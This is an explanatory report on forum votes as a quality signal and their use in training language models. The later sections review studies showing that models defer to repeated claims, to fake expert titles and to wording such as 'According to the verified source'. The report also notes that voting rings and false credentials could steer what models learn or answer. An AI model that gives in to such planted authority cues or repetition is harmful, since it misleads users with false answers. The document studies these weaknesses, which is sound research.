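Voters can reward correctness only if they can recognise it. Suppose each voter chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, independently of the others, and has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. A majority of three voters will be right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will be right 98% of the time. Now suppose the wrong answer is simpler and its flaw is hard to see, so each voter has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. More votes then make the result worse, because a majority of three will be right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time.

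Most answers get far fewer than 101 votes. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) calculated average answer scores for about 418,000 users, whose gender was inferred from their usernames. The mean was 2.04 for men and 1.69 for women. With scores this low, one or two voters can decide which of two answers ranks higher.

Even large numbers of votes may contain little information. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people saw pairs of images from Reddit and chose the one they preferred. A person picked the image with more net votes on Reddit only about 57% of the time.

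To express this as a number of people, the team simulated small panels, used each panel's choices to predict another person's choice, and found that a panel of 2.39 people would predict as well as Reddit's votes. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, yet those votes predicted people's preferences less well than a poll of three people would. Reddit's voters had not compared the two images side by side, and an image's vote total also depends on when it was posted and how many people saw it.

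The 2.39 figure depends on the best possible use of each panel's choices. With a cruder method that treats one person's choice as near certainty, about 11 people were needed to match Reddit. The experiment also measured taste in images, which has no correct answer, so although it shows that a large vote total can be a weak signal, it doesn't show how often Reddit's voters favour false statements.

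Early votes can also influence later ones. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a news site similar to Reddit by randomly changing the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificially raised rating was 32% more likely to rate it favourably than if it had been left alone, and the average final rating of these comments was 25% higher. Artificially lowered ratings had no such lasting effect, because other readers offset them with positive votes.

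Because the changes were random, this is strong evidence that people follow earlier votes, at least on some subjects. The effect appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not information technology or economics, so it may be weak among programmers on Stack Overflow. An early vote could still help an answer there by moving it up the page, even if later readers judge for themselves.

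Acceptance can similarly affect an answer's position. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) tries to estimate quality from biased votes. It discards all votes an answer received after being accepted, partly because Stack Exchange has fixed accepted answers at the top of the page, which may distort later voting. According to the study, askers choose an answer they consider good enough, which may not be the best one.

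A missing acceptance mark is even harder to interpret. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for people who build software on the Ethereum blockchain, the acceptance rate fell from 52.2% to 24.3%, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). Changes in what people asked about explain less than 1% of the fall, while changes in who was asking may explain up to 59%. The data can't show whether answers got worse or askers stopped coming back to mark them. A language model developer who treats every unaccepted answer as a failure would mislabel many answers from such a site.

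Askers may also favor a friendly answer over a blunt but more accurate one, though none of these audits tests this. Even if polite answers were accepted more often, politeness might not be the reason, because polite contributors may also write code more carefully. A fair test would randomly show askers either a friendly or a blunt version of the same solution.

### Askers against a blind panel

Names and reputation scores may influence an asker too. Amendola and colleagues review earlier research which found that users tend to vote for people with high reputations regardless of what they write. To remove these cues, the team showed online workers with jobs in information technology only the text of a question and its two answers. Ten workers judged each question, and the team gave more weight to confident choices.

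The panel's choice matched the accepted answer on 66% of 184 questions. Guessing would have matched about half, so askers and the panel agreed to some extent. But the workers often disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

The remaining 34% can't be counted as askers' mistakes, because the workers did not have the asker's problem and may not have known which solution worked. Resnick and colleagues prove that when a question has a correct answer, no fixed panel size is guaranteed to give the same result as checking against the truth. They advise obtaining the truth for at least a sample, which for code could mean running it and having specialists inspect it.

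Amendola and colleagues then used language models to choose the best answer to tens of thousands of questions that both men and women had answered. The models' choices matched the askers' between 47% and 68% of the time. When they differed, askers did not consistently favor men or women, and the differences were below 2%. Men had higher reputations mainly because they posted more, averaging about 30 answers each, compared with 20 for women. This is good evidence that an author's apparent gender had little effect on acceptance in these cases, though it depends on the models' choices being fair.

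The best of those models, the small open model LLaMA-3-8B, matched the human panel 76% of the time, more often than askers did. That figure covers only the 104 questions on which the model chose the same answer regardless of order, and those may have been easier. A high match rate can also hide errors. If human labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect judge will match them 90% of the time. Resnick and colleagues point out that a judge who is right only 80% of the time could also match them 90% of the time by repeating all of the humans' mistakes. The same problem arises when a developer trains a model on votes and then tests it on votes.

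### Corrections and better votes

Some evidence is more favorable to votes as a sign of quality. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025), a study of code quality on Stack Overflow, concluded that users seemed to pay more attention to better solutions. It also found that accepted answers tended to have higher scores, but this is weak support because acceptance itself attracts votes. Longer pieces of code tended to contain more violations, which the study used as a sign of poor quality, so a developer who prefers long answers might collect more faulty code.

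Voters may be better at judging everyday explanations. For *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected 272,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and kept the highest-scoring answer to each. They read a random sample of 500 answers and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question.

This result is much better than any from the code audits, but the standard was easier to meet, because an answer can address every part of a question and still contain a false statement. The team checked answers against automatically collected web pages, which contained a complete answer in only 65% of cases. It also didn't grade lower-scoring answers, so the 94.5% could reflect generally good answers on the forum rather than good voting.

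On Stack Overflow, readers often correct answers in the comments. Among the comments that pointed out obsolete answers in Zhang and colleagues' sample, 78.6% included evidence, 44.8% included an updated solution, and 38.2% came from people new to the discussion. *RAG-Reflect* gives an example in which a comment led the asker to update the answer.

Users updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers and posted a new answer in 6.3% of cases, after an average wait of 118 days. The largest group of insecure answers in the 2019 security study contained 32 answers with similar code. One warned against using the code in a finished product, six had comments about the danger, and 25 had no warning.

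A security warning doesn't necessarily lower an answer's score. In the 2017 study by Fischer and colleagues, insecure answers with a warning averaged 15.5 points, compared with 6.2 for those without one. App developers also copied code with warnings more often. The most likely explanation is popularity, because the more people read an answer, the more likely it is that someone will spot the flaw. Secure answers in the same study scored slightly higher on average than insecure ones, 4.8 against 4.4. The warning figures must come from a different selection of answers, since both are higher than the 4.4 average for all insecure answers.

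Corrections in comments help a model only if its developer keeps the comments. Someone who saves each answer with its score and discards the discussion would keep a popular insecure answer and lose the warning beneath it. An AI search system could miss the warning too, because Stack Overflow displays some comments and hides others, a practice that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) examine in *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers?*

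### When a model makes the same mistake

Researchers can look for the same errors in code that models write. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) gave models unfinished programs to complete and checked whether they used deprecated APIs, which are commands that still exist but that a library's makers have replaced and advise against. All the models had trouble suggesting even a plausible command for the code. Larger models generally did better, as did those with extra training in the programming language. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are a poor guide to how often current ones make such mistakes.

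To explain the mistakes, the study examined open-source projects and found 9,022 uses of deprecated commands and 19,103 uses of their replacements, so 32% of the uses were deprecated. A model could learn outdated habits from these projects even if its training data contained no forum answers. The count is only indirect evidence that this happened, because the developers of models such as GPT-3.5 have not published their training data.

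A forum may contribute very little to an error that it shares with a model. If a deprecated command appears in 300 forum answers and 30,000 project files, removing all of those answers would still leave 99% of the examples. The forum's share could be larger for an obscure problem that people have discussed only there.

People and models can also make the same mistake for the same reason. In the Java software that Fischer and colleagues studied, a programmer who asks for "AES" encryption without naming a mode gets an insecure one by default. Anyone who writes the shortest working version will make that error, whether or not they have seen it on Stack Overflow. Official tutorials and textbooks can also spread an error to both the forum and the model.

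Programmers copy code from forum answers into their projects, and a later correction on the forum doesn't change those copies. Contributors also copy code from projects into answers. Since the release of ChatGPT, some have posted model-written answers, so an error in a recent answer may have come from a model.

Unusual mistakes are better clues than common ones to where a model learned something. Some of the insecure snippets in the 2017 study had simple passphrases written into the code, including "MyDifficultPassw". A model that produced that exact string would almost certainly have learned it from a copy of the code, but the copy might have been in a GitHub project. To find out whether the model learned it from the forum, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the forum's pages.

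## Training experiments that use votes as a measure of quality

The audits found that votes are a poor guide to whether any one answer is correct. But developers of language models use millions of votes, and a model can still learn something from a weak signal if voters' mistakes are mostly random. Several experiments have trained models on votes and measured the result. Most of their tests cover general ability, so the results are better evidence of whether votes are useful to developers than of whether popular contributors knew their subject.

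### Turning votes into labels

In 2019 OpenAI trained its GPT-2 model on about 8 million documents, taken from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma. It treated that score as a rough sign that people had found a page interesting, educational or just funny, and the rule did not distinguish between these reasons. A Reddit post starts with one point from its author, so upvotes from two other people could get a page into the collection.

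Two years later, the AI company Anthropic used a finer scale. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer.

An answer whose votes came to less than zero scored −1.

Suppose three friends upvote a user's answer and the asker, also a friend, accepts it. The votes contribute log₂(1 + 3) = 2 points, and acceptance adds 1, for a score of 3. A rival answer that seven strangers upvoted but the asker didn't accept also scores log₂(1 + 7) = 3.

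The logarithm favours the first few votes because each further point takes twice as many votes as the last. Ignoring rounding, an answer needs 1 upvote to score 1, 3 to score 2, 7 to score 3 and 15 to score 4. This is reasonable because the difference between 0 and 5 upvotes is probably a better sign of an answer's quality than the difference between 500 and 505, which may only reflect how many people visited the page. But it also gives the most weight to the votes that are easiest to fake. Rounding makes faking them easier still, since anything from 2 to 4 upvotes scores 2, so votes from two friends are enough for a score that would otherwise take three.

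In this formula, acceptance counts as much as 8 more upvotes for an answer that has 7, and as much as 101 more for an answer that has 100. Wang and colleagues instead counted acceptance as one extra upvote when they built the preference pairs for *WorldPM*. Under their rule, the friends' answer has 4 votes and ranks below the strangers' answer, which has 7.

Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million training pairs from answers with different scores, so the tied answers in the example can't form a pair. Without the friends' help, the first answer would have scored 0, and the pair would have taught the model to prefer the answer strangers chose. With five upvotes from friends instead of three, the first answer would have scored 4, and the pair would have taught the model to prefer that answer instead.

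The team then replaced the scores in each pair with the labels "good" and "bad". This discarded most of the formula's precision, because narrow and wide gaps in score produced the same labels. Training on these labels worked better than training on the ranking, by about 5 percentage points when the model later had 500 examples of a new task to learn from, and by about 2 points when it had 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a detailed ranking from one forum teaches a model habits that it has to unlearn elsewhere.

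Training first on pairs of forum posts ranked by votes helped large models learn new tasks from fewer examples. These tasks included choosing the better of two summaries and judging ethical questions. Training first on Wikipedia pairs, in which the restored version of a vandalised passage was labelled as better, also helped. Nobody votes on those edits, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from practice at comparing texts rather than from voters' knowledge.

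### What a vote can't compare

A model trained only on votes can be poor at predicting which answers people prefer. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained a small model on Stack Exchange upvotes and tested it on pairs of answers from OpenAI's WebGPT project that people had already compared. The model picked the preferred answer in 51.1% of pairs, about the same as chance. Always picking the longer answer would have been right in 56.7%. The model also gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly.

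Part of the problem is that voters choose only among answers posted under the same question, so a model trained on those choices gets no examples of answers to the wrong question. When Rosset and colleagues added such answers as bad examples, the model's score for ranking Stack Exchange answers rose from 31.2 to 64.3 out of 100. Its accuracy on the WebGPT pairs rose only to 55.7%, still below the accuracy of always picking the longer answer. The model had about 220 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by today's standards. These figures are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would learn from the same votes.

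### A quality filter built from top-scored answers

Votes can also influence text that nobody ever voted on. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared ways of choosing training text from a collection of 240 trillion tokens, and their best quality filter learned partly from Reddit votes. They built it as follows:

1. They took 100,000 questions with their top-scored answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, the Reddit forum for simple explanations. The answer needed a score of at least 5, and the question needed at least three comments. If two answers tied, they took the longer one.
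2. They added 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses that consists mostly of AI-written text. This made 200,000 examples of good text.
3. They drew 200,000 web pages at random to serve as examples of ordinary text.
4. They trained fastText, a simple and very fast program, to tell the two groups apart by their words and pairs of neighbouring words.
5. They used it to score every page that had survived earlier cleaning, and kept the top 10%.

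The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the pages the filter kept. They repeated this with filters trained on other examples of good text. One set was OpenWebText2, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data that also relies on Reddit links with at least three karma. Another was a mix of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, similar to what OpenAI used to filter text for GPT-3.

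| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| No fastText filter | 38.3 | 25.4% |

The core score combines 22 tests of language and knowledge, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The filter that used top-scored answers did best on both, while the other three did worse on the core tests than using no fastText filter. With better training settings, the best filter's advantage over no fastText filter grew to 4.4 points on the core tests and almost 13 on MMLU.

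Although this is strong evidence that the filter works, it is only weak evidence that votes are the reason. Li and colleagues report no comparison that uses the Reddit answers without OpenHermes, so the AI-written half may explain most of the filter's success. Even if the Reddit half helped, its question-and-answer format could matter more than the scores. A fair test would compare a filter built from top-scored answers with one built from randomly chosen answers to the same questions. If the two performed equally well, the votes would have added nothing.

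The low score for OpenWebText2 is another reason for caution, because its pages were also selected using Reddit votes. Votes on links seem to have been less useful than votes on answers, although the two datasets also differ in format and subject.

One gamed answer would hardly affect the filter, because it would be one of 400,000 examples. But a style common to most top-scored answers could greatly affect the finished dataset, because the filter chose its 3.8 trillion tokens. People who want karma on r/ExplainLikeImFive have to please readers who asked for a simple explanation, so the filter favours pages worded like those explanations.

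### Where the filter went next

Other developers have adopted the filter. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used it as one of two fastText filters for an IBM dataset of about 10 trillion tokens. The second filter learned from AI-written textbooks, stories and articles, and from pages that an AI system had graded for educational value, so it used no votes. Keeping only the top 10% of pages leaves too little text for the longest training runs. The IBM team instead combined several milder filters, which kept about two-thirds of the original text.

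There is some evidence that better filters now exist. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) compared four filters by training a model on the output of each. The average test score was 51.4% with the OpenHermes and Reddit filter and 53.8% with a filter that selects pages resembling benchmark questions. That resemblance gives the second filter an advantage in this comparison.

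*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) still described the DataComp-LM filter as widely used, and found that it keeps too little text about code. Models trained on the text it selected did worse at programming than models trained on pages chosen for variety. The shortage of code is a plausible side effect of the Reddit examples, since explanations for a general audience rarely contain code, although the choice of OpenHermes could be responsible too. Developers can make up for the loss by adding code from elsewhere, as Li and colleagues did for their largest model. A similar loss would be harder to notice in a field without its own large collections of text, such as plumbing or tax law.

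A filter that favours simple explanations might also make a model explain everything simply. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. People who weren't told the intended reader guessed the right level about half the time, and placed most of the explanations at high-school level. They guessed right 79% of the time for explanations that the researchers had collected from the web, but those covered only 40 questions, compared with 400 for GPT-4.

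The DataComp-LM filter can't have caused this, because the version of GPT-4 in the study came out a year before the filter did. A model may also drift towards writing for a general reader because most of its users and raters are general readers. To find out whether the filter adds to the problem, researchers would have to compare graduate-level explanations from two models that differ only in whether their developers used it.

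### Three forums, one model

*WorldPM* contains the most direct comparison of votes from different forums. Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 preference pairs each from Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange, and used each set to train a copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. They then gave the three copies five sets of answer pairs from outside the forums:

| Test | Trained on Stack Exchange | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Quora |
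|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the better answer a higher score, so random guessing would average 50. PPE-Human uses the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. PPE-Objective pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgement of what is helpful or harmless. RewardBench and RM-Bench mix several kinds of question, including some with planted flaws.

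The Stack Exchange model came first on every test, by 2.6 to 11.6 points. The Quora model did better than the Reddit model on human preferences but worse on correct answers. Even the Stack Exchange model chose the correct answer in PPE-Objective only 62.1% of the time. ArmoRM, an existing preference model used for comparison, did only slightly better, at 64.3%.

### Why Stack Exchange came first

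The experiment can't establish that Stack Exchange's incentives produce better answers or better votes, even though the site has the most elaborate reputation system of the three. It used the same number of pairs and the same starting model for each forum, but the forums differ in more than their rewards. Reddit threads include jokes and conversation, while Stack Exchange users are expected to answer directly and moderators remove thin replies. People also come to the sites for different reasons and ask about different subjects, and only Stack Exchange lets askers mark an answer as accepted.

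Subject seems to make little difference. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on votes from Stack Overflow, from the mathematics site and from the rest of the network, and the models' scores were within 3 points of one another on every test. A model trained only on mathematics votes judged general conversation about as well as one trained on votes from every subject. But all these sites share a format, a style of moderation and a reputation system, so any of these could explain the network's lead. The result also doesn't cover subjects that are common on Reddit or Quora but rare on Stack Exchange.

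A further experiment suggests that Quora's pairs were less consistent than Stack Exchange's but still useful. The team used a larger preference model to score the answers and discarded every pair that it ranked differently from the voters. Training on the remaining Quora pairs raised the model's score from 69.0 to 85.4 on RewardBench and from 57.7 to 62.9 on PPE-Objective. The filtered Quora model beat the unfiltered Stack Exchange model on three of the five tests and came within a point of it on the other two. The same filtering improved the Stack Exchange model much less.

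Quora's lower score could therefore come from how people vote there, even if many of its answers are as good as Stack Exchange's. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. Incentives could also contribute, since people may vote for entertaining stories on a site that rewards them. However, the larger model keeps the votes that match its own preferences, which doesn't establish that the other votes were mistaken, and the tests may favor the same kinds of answers.

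Using a larger set of Stack Exchange votes, Wang and colleagues trained a model only on pairs in which the larger model had strongly disagreed with the voters. It got 15.8% on RewardBench, whereas random labels would have produced a score close to 50%. The voters in those pairs had therefore consistently preferred something that scores lower on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues regard such votes as real human preferences and kept them in their main experiment, which is reasonable for a study of preferences. But a developer who wants to use votes as a measure of expertise has reason to check what the voters were rewarding.

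To isolate the effect of incentives, researchers would need to compare votes from one site under different rules. For example, they could train one model on Zhihu's votes from before it introduced paid talks in 2016 and another on votes from after. They would also have to account for changes in who used the site.

### Fifteen million pairs

For the main experiment, the team used every suitable pair of answers they could find on Stack Exchange, about 15 million, to train models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Many posts offered nothing to compare, because most questions had only one answer and many answers had no votes. A common question with several answers can therefore contribute to a preference model, but an obscure one that a single specialist answered well cannot.

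In a smaller test, a model trained on pairs of answers that differed by only 1 or 2 votes did about as well as one trained on pairs that differed by 11 or more, apart from a somewhat lower score on RewardBench. A voting ring that turns a narrow loss into a narrow win can therefore change what a model learns as much as one that adds hundreds of votes.

It may seem odd that such narrow wins are useful at all, when one or two careless voters can decide them. The reason is that random mistakes tend to cancel out. If labels favour the better kind of answer with probability *p*, the Bradley–Terry formula settles on a difference between the two scores of

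d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

*d* falls from 2.2 when 90% of the labels are right to 0.4 when only 60% are, but it stays positive, so the model still ranks the better kind of answer first. Mistakes that most voters share, such as favouring a simple answer with a hidden flaw, don't cancel out, and more data only reinforces them.

Length is an example of a shared preference. On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to get more votes. Early in training, the models relied on length even more than voters did. When voters preferred the longer answer, a model predicted their choice 82% of the time, but when they preferred the shorter one, it was right only 57% of the time. With more training, the second figure rose steadily while the first held up. The model eventually learned from the exceptions in the data that voters weren't mainly rewarding length, but a bias without such exceptions would be much harder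 to unlearn.

Results on the outside tests depended on what they measured:

- **Planted flaws.** All three models got better with more data at spotting answers with inserted errors, missing parts or the wrong subject.
- **Correct answers.** The largest model improved across mathematics, programming, science and following instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some of these tests and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
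- **Personal preference.** No model improved steadily with more data at predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained raters or GPT-4, and some got worse.

All three models were trained on the same votes, but only the largest improved consistently. It had probably learned enough in its earlier training to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and training on the votes led it to favour the correct ones. The gains on correct answers therefore don't necessarily mean that it learned any facts from voters. If this explanation is right, votes only need to go to correct answers often enough for the model to learn that preference. They could do the most harm on subjects where the model has learned too little to distinguish a popular wrong answer from a correct one.

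Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference tests showed no progress because many people and AI judges like long, heavily formatted answers, while the trained models gave less and less weight to style. Adjusting for length and formatting put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. But style can't be the whole explanation, because the adjustment didn't produce steady gains from more data and made almost no difference to the results from trained raters.

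### From votes to a chatbot

Developers usually train a vote-trained model further on comparisons they have collected themselves. Wang and colleagues tested whether the 15 million pairs were good preparation for this and found that they were, especially when the later comparisons were scarce. With about 7,000 later comparisons, training on the votes first raised the largest model's accuracy on one set of programming answers from 60.8% to 69.3%. It also raised the model's accuracy on the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors by about 2 points, so votes helped somewhat with personal preference once the model had other examples to learn from. With 800,000 later comparisons, most gains were small and some scores fell.

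The team also tested the effect on a chatbot by training Alibaba's language model QwQ-32B with two preference models, only one of which had first learned from Stack Exchange votes. On Alibaba's internal tests, the votes raised the chatbot's score from 56.6 to 64.5 for programming, from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 70.3 to 71.4 for open-ended questions. This evidence is unusually complete because it runs from forum votes to the behaviour of a finished chatbot. But the internal tests follow a method in which an AI system judges the answers, so a higher score means that the judge liked the answers more, not necessarily that they were more correct.

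Developers now need votes less in some of the areas where votes helped most. Wang and colleagues point out that automatic checks can reward correct mathematics and working code, and that a system can check factual claims against sources it looks up. Preference models remain most important for qualities that no rule can define, such as tone or usefulness, but adding more votes did not steadily improve results there.

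## Controlled tests of which sources models believe

When an AI search system fetches pages that disagree, the name attached to each page may affect which answer the model gives. Several teams have isolated that effect by keeping the claims the same and changing only their stated sources. In these tests, a model "believes" a source if the source's name makes the model more likely to give that source's answer.

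### Two birthdays for one person

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used invented facts so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same fictional person, place or organisation but differed in one detail. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986, and credit the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. The other would give August 14, 1987, and credit a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505, in the style that Reddit suggests to new members. The model had to answer with the letter of one of the two dates.

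The team measured how much the names changed the model's choice:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources),

where P(A) is the probability of choosing the answer in table A, scaled so that the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a 52% chance when neither table has a source, and a 64% chance when the registry's and the user's names appear. Its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. The subtraction removes any other reason the model might have for favouring that date. Many models also favour an answer because of its position, so the team ran each of its 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders.

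Governments ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The gaps between source types could be small, however. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, a government source led a table marked "No source available" by 29.6 points, but led a social media user by only 3.4 points.

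All 13 models also favoured a table credited to an unknown social media user over one marked "No source available". Part of that preference may be a reaction against the label, since naming an individual had mixed effects when the team left the label off.

The tests forced models to choose between two equally plausible facts without reasoning first. To check whether the forced choice had produced the ranking, Schuster and colleagues added a third option, "Can't be answered". Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order. But real forum posts also differ in style, detail and plausibility, and any of these could outweigh a gap of a few points.

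### Followers and copies

All 13 models tended to favour more popular sources, preferring a social media user with 1,000 to 999,999 followers over one with fewer than 100, and a newspaper with a large circulation over one with a small circulation. To check that models weren't simply favouring larger numbers, the team relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. The team didn't run this check on follower counts.

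*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent effect in 12 models. The researchers replaced the names of real news outlets with credentials such as follower counts, and some models preferred the outlets with fewer followers. GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour smaller followings when asked directly which source was better, but larger ones when choosing between news stories with the same content. The two studies' results may differ because they compared different ranges of follower counts. An account with 50 followers is unknown and one with 50,000 is popular, but most people have heard of a news outlet whether it has 5 million followers or 50 million.

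Repetition had a much stronger effect than most differences between sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
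| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In both arrangements with two copies, every model favoured the social media claim over the government's. When two users were named above one table, the models still favoured the government's claim. The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of people who agreed. In Gemma 3 4B, repetition shifted the balance by 33.2 points, turning the government's 3.4-point lead into a lead of about 30 points for the social media user.

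Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking, although further training can work better. The copies were identical and appeared side by side in a short prompt. A search system could delete exact duplicates before the model reads them, but ten posts that make the same claim in different words would be harder to filter out. The experiment doesn't show how strongly reworded copies would influence a model.

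### When an expert endorses the wrong answer

The models were only slightly more likely to choose a fact from a person titled "Prof." or "Dr." than from one titled "Mr." or "Ms.", perhaps because academics are no more likely to know facts such as a person's birthday. Stated expertise had a larger effect in experiments where it was relevant to the question.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added a single line in which someone endorsed an answer, and they varied that person's rank. The medical ranks ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, so only the rank and the endorsed answer could influence the model.

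Endorsements of wrong answers generally reduced accuracy more when the endorser had a higher rank. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, 3.3 points when a third-year student did, 9.3 for a chief resident and 35.6 for a physician. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident, as measured by how concentrated its probabilities were on one answer.

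Deferring to experts isn't always a mistake. When the physician endorsed the correct answer, the same model's accuracy rose by 38.1 points, to 92.4%. If a share *q* of physicians' endorsements were right, its overall accuracy would be

92.4 × q + 18.7 × (1 − q),

which exceeds 54.3% whenever *q* is above about 48%. Real physicians answering questions in their own field should easily meet that standard, but a supplement seller posing as one might not.

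Comparisons between ranks are more reliable in this study than comparisons with the baseline. The team read each model's probabilities for the answer letters without letting it write out any reasoning, and baseline scores in mathematics were only 18% to 36%. Qwen 2.5 14B's mathematics score rose from 29.5% to 40.9% when a professor endorsed a wrong answer, so an extra line of text could change its performance for reasons unrelated to trust. The lack of written reasoning also weakens the study's conclusion that reasoning models are just as easily misled, because they had no chance to work through the problems. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

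In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared how language models respond to answers attributed to experts, friends and other language models. They gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions along with the supposed unanimous answer of one, three, five or nine others. That answer was right half the time, so it carried no useful information. In a further test, one human and one language model gave opposite answers, and the researchers recorded which one a model sided with when it changed its original answer.

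| Type of question | Gave the wrong answer of nine experts | Gave the wrong answer of nine language models | Switched to the expert over a language model | Switched to the friend over a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

The models would have given some of those wrong answers anyway. On reading comprehension, they were wrong 10% to 12% of the time without a group, so nine language models raised the error rate by only about 5 points, while nine experts raised it by about 25. Nine friends had roughly the same influence as nine language models. The switching percentages are high but cover few cases, since models changed their answers only 7% to 13% of the time when an expert and another model disagreed.

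### "According to the verified source"

A source may not need a name or a profession to sway a model. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models free-response trivia questions and added a note beginning "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. With the note, seven of the models got wrong 45% to 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without it.

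On a separate set of 1,024 questions, they compared the note with a user who wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure" before giving the same wrong answer:

| Model | Correct answers overturned by the note | Rise in wrong answers with the note | Rise in wrong answers with the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 points | 20.8 points |
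| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% | 78.1 points | 15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

The other three models, Qwen3.5 and two versions of OLMo, responded to the user nearly as much as to the note. Developers have worked to stop models from agreeing with whatever users tell them, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 suggest that a model can resist a user and still defer to a supposedly verified source.

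The note's wording also affected the five open models, which changed the fewest answers after a hedged suggestion and the most after the "verified source" version. Every version gave the same wrong answer, so the difference must come from how authoritative the note sounded.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a model can resist such a note, though the study doesn't establish why. The scoring program could read only about 77% of Gemini's replies, compared with more than 90% for every other model. Even if the note had caused errors in all the unreadable replies, Gemini would still have had the lowest rate of such errors among the eight models. A model could avoid these errors by ignoring all outside information, but it would then work poorly in a search system. A full test would therefore have to check whether the model accepts true corrections.

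### What a contributor could gain

An expert or an impostor can write "board-certified physician" in a forum post without proof, and the results suggest that this could make a model more likely to adopt the post's advice. Fenda verified thousands of its experts, but an ordinary forum post usually contains no evidence of the writer's credentials beyond the claim itself. The incentive to claim credentials is strongest for people who profit when readers follow their advice.

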